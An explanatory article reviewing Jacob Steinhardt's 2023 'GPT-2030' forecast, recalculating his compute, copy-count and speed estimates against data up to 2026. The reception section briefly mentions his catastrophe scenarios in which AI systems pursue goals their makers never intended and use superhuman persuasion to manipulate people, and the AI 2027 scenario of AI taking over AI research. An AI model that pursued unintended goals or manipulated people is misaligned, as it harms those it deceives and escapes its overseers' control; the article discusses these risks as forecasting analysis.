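# Jacob Steinhardt's "What will GPT-2030 look like?": the forecast, its method and how it has held up

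## The forecast of June 2023 and the case for extrapolating trends

Jacob Steinhardt's *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023) forecasts what large AI models will be able to do in 2030, how fast they will be and how many copies will run at once. Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published it on his blog, Bounded Regret, on 7 June 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released GPT-4. He measured several trends in AI progress and extended them by seven years. The result was a hypothetical model, GPT2030, that writes code and proves theorems better than most professionals, thinks several times faster than people, and runs as about a million simultaneous copies.

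According to the profiles titled *Jacob Steinhardt* at the Hertz Foundation and at LawZero, a safety research non-profit, he is an associate professor of statistics who did his doctorate at Stanford and then worked at OpenAI. He also runs Transluce, a non-profit lab he co-founded to build public tools for understanding AI systems. GPT-4's skill at coding, brainstorming and letter-writing had surprised many people, and a year earlier Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, had surprised Steinhardt and many competitive forecasters. He wrote the GPT2030 post so that the next surprise would come from a forecast in 2023 instead of from a system already rolling out in 2030. He argued that if the forecast was right, people should already be preparing for effects on the order of a trillion dollars or ten million lives.

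A large language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often shorter than a word; Steinhardt assumed four tokens for every three words. Each run of the model's computation, called a forward pass, produces one token. Developers train a model by running it over huge amounts of text and adjusting the billions of numbers inside it, called weights, to improve its predictions. They measure the computation this takes in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. To compare models with people, Steinhardt took 500 tokens a minute as the speed of human thought. A human-year of work is the amount a model would write at that speed in a year without stopping.

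GPT2030 refers to any large model with the abilities, computing resources and speed that trends project for 2030, not to an OpenAI product. Such a model would probably be trained on images and other data as well as text.

### Zeroth-order and first-order forecasts

Steinhardt thought that most people forecast AI by looking at the best current system and adding whatever improvement feels reasonable. He called this a zeroth-order forecast and expected it to be too low in a fast-moving field. In a first-order forecast, the forecaster measures the rate of change over some past period, extends it forward, and adjusts for any reasons to expect a slowdown or speedup. The names come from calculus, where a zeroth-order approximation to a curve uses only its current height and a first-order one also uses its slope.

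A forecast he had made the year before, Steinhardt (2022), *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, shows the arithmetic. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for scoring models, and MATH, which his group had helped create, consists of hard high-school competition problems. The best score on it was 6.9% in March 2021 and 50.3% at the end of June 2022. What would it be a year later? A zeroth-order forecaster might look at the 50%, reflect that the unsolved problems are the harder ones, and say 55% or 60%. Steinhardt put the past rate at about 2.9 points a month, so that twelve more months would give

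50.3 + 12 × 2.9 = 85.1%.

(The two dates are nearly 16 months apart, so the rate was really closer to 2.7, which takes about two points off the answer.) He didn't believe 85%. On other benchmarks a huge early gain had usually given way to slower ones, and he guessed that MATH would now move at 60% of its former pace:

50.3 + 0.6 × 12 × 2.9 ≈ 71%.

The 60% is still a guess, but it answers a narrower question than what the score will be, and anyone who disagrees can try another number and see what changes.

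Steinhardt applied the same approach to several quantities for GPT2030. He used projections of future computing power and training data, the pace of improvement on particular benchmarks, the measured speed of current models, and scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute.

### The five predictions

| What Steinhardt predicted for GPT2030 | Median | Range |
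|---|---|---|
| Superhuman skill at specific tasks: coding, hacking, mathematics, perhaps protein engineering | – | none given |
| Speed of thought and work, in words per minute | 5 times human speed | 0.5 to 20 times |
| Work that the computers used for training could do by running copies of the model | 1.8 million human-years | 0.4 to 10 million |
| Learning by many copies that pool what they learn | 2,500 human-years a day | none given |
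| Training on new kinds of data, possibly molecular structures, network traffic, machine code, astronomical images or brain scans | – | none given |

Steinhardt estimated the speed by weighing faster hardware and software against larger models, the amount of work from projected training compute, and the rate of learning from the number of copies. For comparison, he guessed that the figures for GPT-4 were 130,000 human-years of work and 125 human-years of learning per day. His medians imply a 14-fold increase in work and a 20-fold increase in learning. He called all five properties his median bet and doubted that the model of 2030 would be "GPT-4 but a bit better".

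Each range runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile of Steinhardt's estimate, so he thought the true value was as likely to fall outside it as inside. If models in 2030 run at 30 times human speed, for example, they will be above his range, an outcome to which he gave a 25% chance. Even so, the ranges are wide. The top of the range is 40 times the bottom for speed and 25 times the bottom for work.

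Steinhardt added that his ranges were probably too narrow. He had forecast only the main line of development, in which models like GPT-4 keep growing much as before, and had assigned no probability to other outcomes, such as a new kind of model or a long interruption in chip supply.

### Steinhardt's record from 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Steinhardt's group commissioned forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasts for the first year were inaccurate enough that he gave a workshop talk about them, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022).

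| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

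The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Weak incentives may explain part of this, since the average payout was about $80 per benchmark. Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score separately, and the June 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast. In 2021, Steinhardt himself had found the Hypermind crowd's projection of about 52% on MATH by 2025 startlingly high.

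This result doesn't quite show that extrapolating the trend would have beaten the forecasters' intuition. The 50.3% came from Minerva, which Google released on the day the question closed. The best score before it was about 7%, so the forecasters' 12.7% would have been too high a day earlier. MATH was also new in 2021, so they had no trend on it to extrapolate. They did have the history of other benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, scores had risen from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year. That precedent was a reason to give a much wider range on MATH, though not to predict any particular number.

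The forecasts of July 2022 are a better test, because this time Steinhardt made them himself, in a one-hour exercise with his research group, and wrote out his reasons. For MATH, he considered both the trend figure of 71% and a list of untried improvements, which he thought would add 21 points if a large lab made the effort. He allowed a 12% chance of no significant progress and moved his forecast slightly towards the crowd's on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. His final medians were 73% for MATH and 82% for MMLU.

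The scores in June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Both were near the middle of his forecasts, at the 41st and 66th percentiles respectively. He had given a 41% chance that the MATH score would be at or below its actual value, and a 66% chance that the MMLU score would be.

His trend calculations were more accurate than his final forecasts. For MMLU, he had estimated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already yield 74.2%, then added a year of progress at three-quarters of the earlier rate to reach 85%. The slowed trends, 71% for MATH and 85% for MMLU, were each within a point and a half of the result, while the medians he chose after weighing other considerations missed by three or four points. This accuracy depended on the slowdown, without which the MATH trend would have overshot by 15 points. He could not have derived the 60% he used for MATH from the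 trend itself.

Other forecasters answered the same questions or similar ones. By his own reckoning, the Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. When he registered his prediction, he called the Hypermind forecasters' median of 72.5% for MMLU too low. In a large 2022 tournament on existential risk, forecasters predicted MATH and MMLU scores for later years and also underestimated progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters, who are generalists with strong track records, underestimated it most.

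Steinhardt graded his reasoning as well as his numbers. The new MATH record came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. He had forgotten that larger models usually also learn from more data, and that a new record-holder can be worse than the old one in some respect. This model had trained on about 1.5 billion tokens of specialised mathematical data, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. He noted that companies may use tricks they never report, and that known tricks can go unused because nobody has got around to trying them. He also reminded himself to leave room for "other" possibilities, which he had admitted he failed to do in the GPT2030 ranges too.

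This record covers only two questions over one year, a limit Steinhardt himself pointed out. The GPT2030 forecast looks seven years ahead, and most of its numbers are for growing quantities with no ceiling at 100%. If a forecaster believes something triples every year when it actually quadruples, the forecast will be too low by a factor of 1.3 after one year and 7.5 after seven. The good results of 2023 are a reason to prefer measured rates to impressions, but they give little reason to trust the particular values for 2030.

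### How later forecasts fared

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked a larger group of 421 people to predict where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the answers. The median forecaster did well on benchmarks. For FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the forecast was 88% and the best score was 80.9%. The clear miss was Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, where the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. Based on explanations that some respondents left, Epoch AI suspected that forecasters missed partly because they had not extended the benchmark's existing trend.

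The revenue forecasts had the opposite problem. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. Many respondents had used roughly the method Steinhardt recommends, extrapolating from growth of two to three times a year, but the rate changed and revenue grew about 4.8-fold. An outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion explains part of the error, but Epoch AI calculated that tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion.

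*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed forecast of the period, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. It drew on trend extrapolation, wargames and expert feedback. The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, graded its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75%, but the group preferred to average by category because nearly half of the predictions concerned computing power. The speedup that AI gives to AI research was among the things running late.

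Nine months later that judgement had reversed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. From this they calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on this measure. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%.

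AI that speeds up AI research is the hardest case for first-order forecasting, because the progress being forecast changes its own rate. A reader raised this point in a 2023 comment on Steinhardt's post. If GPT2030 would greatly accelerate AI research, then a model of 2027 should already accelerate it substantially, and the abilities that Steinhardt dated to 2030 would arrive sooner. His method calls for adjusting the trend when there is reason to expect a speedup, but his calculations for 2030 don't include this feedback.

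### Reception and GPT2030++

Moderators of LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, curated the post, meaning they picked it out for readers' attention. The curator valued how concrete it was and wanted someone to explore what the world would look like with a million hours of human thinking available on short notice.

Steinhardt took up part of that himself in November 2023, when he based four catastrophe scenarios on the forecast. They cover both deliberate misuse and AI systems that pursue goals their makers never intended. The scenarios required a stronger system, which he called GPT2030++. It adds human-level planning, decision-making and world-modelling to GPT2030. He didn't extrapolate trends to predict these additions. He argued that human-level ability was a modest assumption for a system already superhuman at other tasks, and he gave no date for GPT2030++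 beyond the "medium-term future".

Steinhardt's forecast about persuasion had meanwhile become firmer. In June he wrote that GPT2030 could become very good at manipulating people if someone used its parallel learning for that purpose. By November he listed superhuman persuasion among the system's assumed skills and described GPT2030's abilities, including this one, as roughly his median estimate for 2030.

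## Estimating how many copies could run

Steinhardt's estimate of 1.8 million human-years of work starts from how companies train large models. Companies run many copies of the model at once on thousands of chips, and each copy processes a different part of the data. When training ends, the developer can run the finished model on the same chips, so the computing power used for training gives a rough minimum for how many copies the developer can run.

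Steinhardt used the term "training overhang" for the ratio of a model's training compute to the compute needed for one forward pass, which is the number of forward passes the training compute could run. *Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong post about the likely number of human-level AI systems, gives the general formula as available compute divided by the compute one system needs. Steinhardt used training compute as the available compute because any developer must have at least that much. He thought a company with strong reasons to do so could run perhaps ten times more copies by buying extra computing power. He roughly estimated that GPT-4's training had used only about 0.01% of the world's computing resources, though he expected later runs to use a larger share and leave less room for expansion.

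Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects to the idea that a company would train an AI researcher on a large cluster and then run millions of copies on the same cluster. A company that wants its AI to improve itself also needs those chips for experiments and for training the next model. This is a good reason to expect fewer copies in practice, but it doesn't change Steinhardt's figure, which is an estimate of how many copies the chips could run.

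### From GPT-3 to 2030

Steinhardt began with GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. Training it took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. One forward pass takes 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP, or two operations for each of the model's 175 billion parameters (another name for weights). The overhang was therefore

3.1 × 10²³ ÷ 3.5 × 10¹¹ ≈ 9 × 10¹¹ forward passes.

Steinhardt derived a human thinking rate of 500 tokens a minute from research on human thought. At that rate, a human-year is about 263 million tokens, so GPT-3's overhang is about 3,400 human-years.

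He then estimated the training compute of a 2030 model from two forecasts. Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) had extrapolated from more than 500 earlier models to 4.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, with a range from 5.1 × 10²⁶ to 3.0 × 10³⁰. The Metaculus forecasters' estimate, for the start of 2031, was 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about a twentieth as much. Steinhardt took the geometric mean of the two central figures (the square root of their product) and got 1.0 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 33,000 times GPT-3's training compute.

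The overhang grows much more slowly than that, because a developer with more compute also trains a larger model, and a larger model costs more to run. According to the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 finding from DeepMind, the best use of a bigger budget is to increase model size and training data in equal proportion. Training cost is proportional to size times data, so each grows with the square root of compute:

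√33,000 ≈ 180, and 3,400 × 180 ≈ 620,000 human-years.

GPT-3 was a poor starting point because OpenAI had made it too large and trained it on too little data. Steinhardt estimated that the ideal model for the same budget would have been a quarter of the size and used a quarter of the compute for each forward pass. Multiplying the earlier figure by 4 gives 2.5 million human-years. He gave a range of 0.8 to 9 million, based on the middle half of the Metaculus forecast for training compute. The top of that middle half was 132 times the bottom, but taking the square root reduces the ratio to about 11.

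Metaculus also forecast that the largest model of 2030 would have 2.5 × 10¹⁵ parameters. A model that big would take so much compute to run that the overhang would stay close to GPT-3's. Steinhardt rejected this calculation because the largest model is unlikely to be the best one. He gave BaGuaLu, a model with 174 trillion parameters, as an example.

### Scarce text and synthetic data

Could developers find enough data? A standard rule of thumb shows why this matters so much. Training costs about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token: 2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. Running the model costs only the 2. The number of parameters cancels out, so

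training overhang ≈ 3 × number of training tokens.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, and tripling that gives the 9 × 10¹¹ passes above. If the training data stops growing, so does the overhang, however much compute the developer has.

For a pessimistic case, Steinhardt used a projection by Villalobos and colleagues (2022) that high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, would run out by 2026, while lower-quality web text would last beyond 2030. If only high-quality text were useful, datasets, and with them the overhang, would grow 8-fold by 2030 instead of 180-fold.

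Steinhardt's optimistic case was synthetic data, meaning text that models write to train themselves or other models. Huang and colleagues (2022) had a model write 32 chains of reasoning for each problem and then trained it on some of them. Steinhardt assumed that 5 of the 32 would be used. Each training example would then take 32/5 = 6.4 forward passes to generate, plus the equivalent of 2 for the backward pass, for a total of 8.4, or 2.8 times the usual 3. With a fixed amount of compute, this means a smaller model and fewer examples, so the overhang rises only by a factor of √2.8, or about 1.7, which increases the growth from 180-fold to 300-fold.

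Steinhardt found the pessimistic case hard to believe, since developers would almost certainly find some use for low-quality or synthetic text. He guessed growth of 12 to 200 times, with a central value of 100. This gave him a final estimate of 1.8 million human-years, and he widened the range to 0.4 to 10 million.

To convert years of work into a number of copies, Steinhardt assumed that the training run would last less than 1.2 years. The chips used for training could then run at least 1.5 million copies at human speed. A shorter run with the same total compute would need more chips at once, and those chips could run more copies. A nine-month run, for example, would give 2.4 million.

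### Checking the estimate

The inputs to the final step don't quite produce Steinhardt's figure of 1.8 million. Multiplying GPT-3's 3,400 human-years by 4 for its size and by the stated growth factor of 100 gives 1.36 million. Reaching 1.8 million requires a growth factor of about 132. Steinhardt's post doesn't explain the difference, which is small compared with his range.

The rule of thumb allows a second check, on training data, that is also missing from the post. In Steinhardt's central case, the training overhang of 1.8 million human-years implies about 158 trillion training tokens. Meta reported about 15 trillion for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, and Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025. The central case needs about 4.4 times Qwen3's data, or enough synthetic data to have the same effect. His pessimistic case implies just under 10 trillion tokens, which Meta had already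 passed by 2024.

The table shows what happens to the 1.8 million when one input changes and the others stay put. These recalculations are not Steinhardt's.

| Input | Changed to | Human-years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute in 2030 | 5.1 × 10²⁶ to 3.0 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 0.4 to 31 million |
| Growth factor after adjusting for data | 8 to 300, instead of 132 | 0.1 to 4.1 million |
| Correction for GPT-3's size | None, instead of 4 | 0.45 million |
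| Tokens per word | 2, instead of 1.33 | 1.2 million |

Training compute affects the estimate most because forecasts of it differed so widely. But a tenfold error in the compute projection changes the estimate only about threefold, while a tenfold error in the amount of data changes it tenfold. The last row reflects Steinhardt's own view that 1.5 or even 2 tokens per word is more realistic than the 1.33 he used.

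### Why other forecasters got larger numbers

The researchers Ajeya Cotra, in 2020, and Tom Davidson, in 2023, had done similar calculations and got larger numbers. Steinhardt guessed that the difference came mainly from how he treated the shortage of text. This can explain only a modest gap, because his adjustment for data lowered his estimate from 2.5 million to 1.8 million.

Steinhardt's estimate differs much more from that of Holden Karnofsky, who drew on Cotra's work. Karnofsky wrote in 2022 that the computing power used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Steinhardt cited the figure as 100 million, about 56 times his own, and noted that Karnofsky assumed a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP, 100 times larger than his. Under the square-root rule, a run that size would raise Steinhardt's estimate tenfold, to 18 million. The remaining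 factor of 5 or 6 comes from other differences in method. By the rule of thumb, 100 million human-years would take nearly 9 quadrillion training tokens, which is hard to reconcile with a model that learns mainly from human text.

AI 2027's later *Compute Forecast* also gives a much higher estimate than Steinhardt's, and for an earlier date. It projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its compute to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, equivalent to about 50 million copies at human speed. The forecast assumes large efficiency gains and specialised chips, which Steinhardt's estimate does not include.

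### Training compute since 2023

In September 2026 Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and put the growth of training compute for frontier language models at roughly 5 times a year. Steinhardt's 10²⁸ is 20 times Grok 4's figure. Counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the trend gets there in

ln 20 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 1.9 years,

or around May 2027. At the ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval, 4 and 6 times a year, the date moves to September or March of that year. Steinhardt's compute figure for 2030 therefore looks low.

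The date depends on a trend that may already have been interrupted. By September 2026 the trend implied a training run about seven times larger than Grok 4's, but Epoch AI knew of none that large. Secrecy may be part of the reason, and Epoch AI labels its own figure for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as speculative. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a real pause in the growth of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Companies ran short of chips, and researchers found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Epoch AI's researchers expected growth to resume with GPT-6, which OpenAI has since released. Even if the trend had restarted from Grok 4's level in September 2026, it would not reach 10²⁸ FLOP until mid-2028.

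Growth could also slow later, for two reasons. Epoch AI found that training runs have been getting longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which accounts for about a third of the growth in compute. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and companies will reach that limit around 2027. The leading labs' compute can also grow faster than total chip production only while they can take over chips from other companies. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI expects the top labs' share to rise a lot within a few years, after which their growth would depend more on total chip production.

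The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If training runs reached 10²⁸ FLOP in mid-2027 and then grew only at that rate, they would reach about 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP by mid-2030. Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* gave a similar figure, about 10²⁹. Putting 10²⁹ into Steinhardt's formula raises his estimate to 5.7 million human-years, which is still within his range.

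Money is also a constraint. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. At the same price per operation, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would cost nearly $10 billion, though cheaper chips will lower that. Despite the cost, Epoch AI projects more than 200 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2030. The first, Grok 3, appeared in February 2025. Steinhardt's count covers a single developer, and many others will have large fleets too.

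### How newer models change the calculation

The square-root rule has held up worse than the compute projection. For a run of Grok 4's size, it gives an overhang of about 550,000 human-years. Under the rule, the compute needed for each forward pass should also keep rising, but it hasn't. In October 2025 Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that GPT-5 uses 1 to 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, about what GPT-3 needed five years earlier. At that rate, the compute for a training run as large as Grok 4's could run a model for 3 to 19 million human-years, which is more than Steinhardt's median for 2030 with a twentieth of the compute.

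One reason is that many newer models use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5 assumes 50 to 300 billion active parameters. The rule that the overhang is three times the training tokens still holds in ordinary training, since the number of active parameters determines the compute needed per token for both training and running. But with fewer active parameters, the same amount of compute can process far more tokens. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the chips still have to store the whole model.

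The rule does not hold for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a checker scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour what worked. Most of the compute can go into generating attempts, much as in Steinhardt's synthetic-data case. If a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for all earlier training, the overhang doubles, because the finished model needs no more compute per token than before.

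The same training has also made models write out long reasoning before they answer, so each token represents less work. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. Steinhardt's rate for a person is 30,000 tokens an hour. On tasks like these, a human-year of tokens therefore equals roughly a third to a thirtieth of a year of human work, which could cancel most or all of the gain from forward passes that need less compute.

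Chips also do less useful arithmetic when generating text than their specifications suggest. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's chips achieve 5–30% of their maximum when running models, partly because they wait for data from memory. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by FLOP. Steinhardt's overhang counts only FLOP, so it overstates the number of copies if chips are less efficient at running models than at training them.

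Finally, a model's last training run uses only part of its developer's compute. Epoch AI estimated that about 44% of OpenAI's compute goes to running models and the rest to training and experiments. A count based on one training run leaves out the chips used to serve customers or test new ideas. A company could in principle use all of those chips to run copies, but its research would stop.

### How many copies can run now

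Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI starts from the chips that serve users rather than from the training run. In autumn 2025 these chips were equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100s and could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate based on the number of ChatGPT messages came to about 20 trillion, and Epoch AI settled on 19 trillion.

Dividing by the amount a person thinks in an eight-hour day gave 80 million digital workers, while dividing by the tokens GPT-5 needs for a day of software tasks gave 2.4 to 24 million. The combined median was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The older approach of dividing compute by an estimate of the human brain's processing power would have given about 100,000.

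Nineteen trillion tokens a day is equivalent to about 26 million copies running nonstop at human speed, the unit Steinhardt used. He had projected 1.5 million for 2030. By this crude count, OpenAI passed his figure more than four years early, though it was using chips bought to serve customers, which he had deliberately left out of his estimate.

Estimates for the whole world are higher still. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) based their estimate on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They defined an agent as one continuously running session of a model. Chips made with the memory shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model. Delays in building data centres could postpone the use of those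 chips.

Capacity is also growing much faster than Steinhardt's numbers imply. He expected a 14-fold rise between GPT-4 and GPT2030, or about 1.5-fold a year. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Global capacity and one model's overhang are different quantities, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. Epoch AI reports in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand has been rising even faster than supply, and expects higher prices for the best models and a shift of everyday users to smaller ones.

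## Estimating how fast copies work and learn

Every figure in human-years depends on an assumed speed of human thought. Steinhardt compared several rates. People speak about 160 words a minute, read about 300 and can follow sped-up speech at about 400. For silent thought, he used two rates from Korba (2016), because people often think in flashes of a few words instead of full sentences. Counting only those words ("elliptic" thought) gives 380 a minute, while counting the full sentences they stand for ("extended" thought) gives about 4,200. Steinhardt chose 380 because most of the other rates fell between 300 and 400. At four tokens to three words, that is about 500 tokens a minute.

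At the extended rate, his estimate of 1.8 million human-years would fall to about 163,000, and a model he put at 5 times human speed would run at less than half human speed. Steinhardt acknowledged that the comparison could err in either direction. Models write finished code and arguments with references, which take people far longer than thinking does. But models are also wordy, so each word conveys less.

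### Speeds in 2023 and 2026

Lev McKinney ran the speed tests for Steinhardt in April 2023. He asked each model to count upwards from 1 and cut it off after a set number of tokens, from 100 to 1,900. He then fitted a line to the times to separate the writing speed from the fixed delay before each reply. GPT-4 wrote 493 tokens a minute, almost exactly the human rate, and the smaller GPT-3.5-turbo wrote 1,641. In a family of open models, a model ten times larger was about four times slower. By the time Steinhardt published in June, GPT-4 had reached about 720 tokens a minute.

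Larger models are slower, especially if they have more layers, because layers run one after another. Better chips and software make models faster. Steinhardt spent more than ten hours looking at data on both and was still very uncertain which effect would be larger by 2030. He settled on 5 times human speed because he thought further gains would have diminishing practical value beyond roughly that point. His median therefore rests on a guess about what users would want, and it relies much less on a measured trend than his estimate of compute does.

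By mid-2026 many models had passed it. The June figures below come from MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), a leaderboard of third-party measurements. The August figure comes from *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*, a DeepLearning.AI news item. The last column divides each speed by 8.3 tokens a second (500 a minute).

| Model | Date | Tokens per second | Multiple of human rate |
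|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 8.2 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | April 2023 | 27 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | August 2026 | 78 | 9 |
| GPT-5 Codex | June 2026 | 195 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | June 2026 | 222 | 27 |
| Mercury 2 | June 2026 | 1,075 | 129 |

Three of these already exceed 20 times human speed, the top of Steinhardt's range for 2030. But a model that writes 20 times faster than a person thinks doesn't necessarily finish 20 times sooner, because newer models write long reasoning before they answer. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max)* reports that the model takes 208 seconds to begin its answer and averages 19.1 minutes per test task, compared with a median of 12.5 minutes for similar models. Developers can also save time by reducing the number of steps a model needs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of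 computer use, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Demand for speed has also continued past 5 times, and labs now charge extra for it. In February 2026, Anthropic began offering a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times faster at six times the normal price (Willison, 2026). The premium has since shrunk, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a fast mode with up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the price, or $80 per million output tokens instead of $40.

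### Trading copies for speed

Steinhardt argued that developers could run a model much faster than its default speed if they ran fewer copies of it. He had worked out the size of this tradeoff a year earlier in *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (Steinhardt, 2022).

A forward pass consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, one after another. Developers split each matrix into square blocks, put each block on a different chip, and have the chip process a batch of requests together. The arithmetic for each chip is proportional to the height of the block times its width times the size of the batch. Suppose a developer divides all three by *k*. Each chip then has only 1/*k*³ as much arithmetic to do. But it gets less use out of each number it fetches from memory, so it spends more time waiting and works at 1/*k* of its former efficiency. The multiplication takes

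(1/*k*³) ÷ (1/*k*) = 1/*k*²

of the time it took before. Each copy therefore runs *k*² times faster, while throughput, the total output of all the copies, falls *k*-fold. The number of copies falls *k*³-fold.

Steinhardt's example used *k* = 5. A model that already runs at 5 times human speed becomes 25 times faster, reaching 125 times human speed. Throughput falls to a fifth and the number of copies to 1/125, so 1.8 million copies become 14,400, each of which does a year's work in about three days.

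His post originally gave the number of agents as 360,000, because he had divided the number of copies by 5 instead of 125. Tom Davidson noticed the mistake, and a commenter on LessWrong passed it on, pointing out that the developer would be getting computation for free. 360,000 of the faster agents would do five times as much work per day as the original 1.8 million copies, even though they would be using the same chips less efficiently. Steinhardt replied that he had fixed the number, but the LessWrong copy still has 360,000.

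The corrected figure still depends on the exchange rate, which Steinhardt expected to hold for speedups of at least 100 times. He knew that delays in passing data between chips would eventually get in the way, but he left them out of the calculation. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, put them in. After each multiplication the chips have to combine their results, and this takes longer the more chips there are. In Erdil's simplest model, the time to produce one token on *N* chips is about

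*a*(√*N* − 1) + *b*/*N*,

where *b* is the time one chip would need to read all the model's weights from memory, and *a* depends on the number of layers and the delay between chips. Adding chips shrinks the second term but increases the first, so beyond some number they make the model slower.

For GPT-3 on Nvidia's H100 chips, Erdil's inputs give *a* ≈ 0.77 milliseconds and *b* ≈ 106 milliseconds. Speed peaks at 42 chips, with 148 tokens a second, or 18 times human speed. Steinhardt had imagined spreading GPT-3 over 576 chips of the previous generation. He had also calculated that the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla could complete a forward pass in 0.7 milliseconds, or about 1,400 tokens a second. For a Llama model of the same size on newer chips, Erdil's formula gives a maximum of 234 tokens a second.

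Erdil also built a fuller model that accounts for limits on how much data the network can carry and for speculative decoding, in which a small language model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. Its estimates of the maximum speed of five well-known language models on H100s range from 106 to 215 tokens a second, or 13 to 26 times human speed. Reaching Steinhardt's figure of 125 times human speed would require about 1,040 tokens a second.

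In one setup measured in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026), raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's throughput from about 5,900 to 200. Throughput fell about 30-fold for a 10-fold gain in speed, while Steinhardt's rule predicts a fall of about 3-fold. If the same relationship held for a 25-fold speedup, which is a rough extrapolation, his 1.8 million copies would shrink to about 700 instead of 14,400.

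Mercury 2 shows that very high speeds are possible, and engineers are still finding ways to reduce the delays. Shan and colleagues tested TileRT, software that runs the whole model as one continuous program instead of thousands of small ones. With a 744-billion-parameter model on eight Nvidia B200 chips, it reached 494 tokens a second, about 59 times human speed. But the chips could serve only one request at a time.

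### How long the work would take

Steinhardt also wrote that GPT2030 could do its 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. Each of 1.8 million copies would run at 5 times human speed and so finish a year's work in that time. This assumes that the developer has enough chips to run that many copies at that speed, and by his own figures, it might not.

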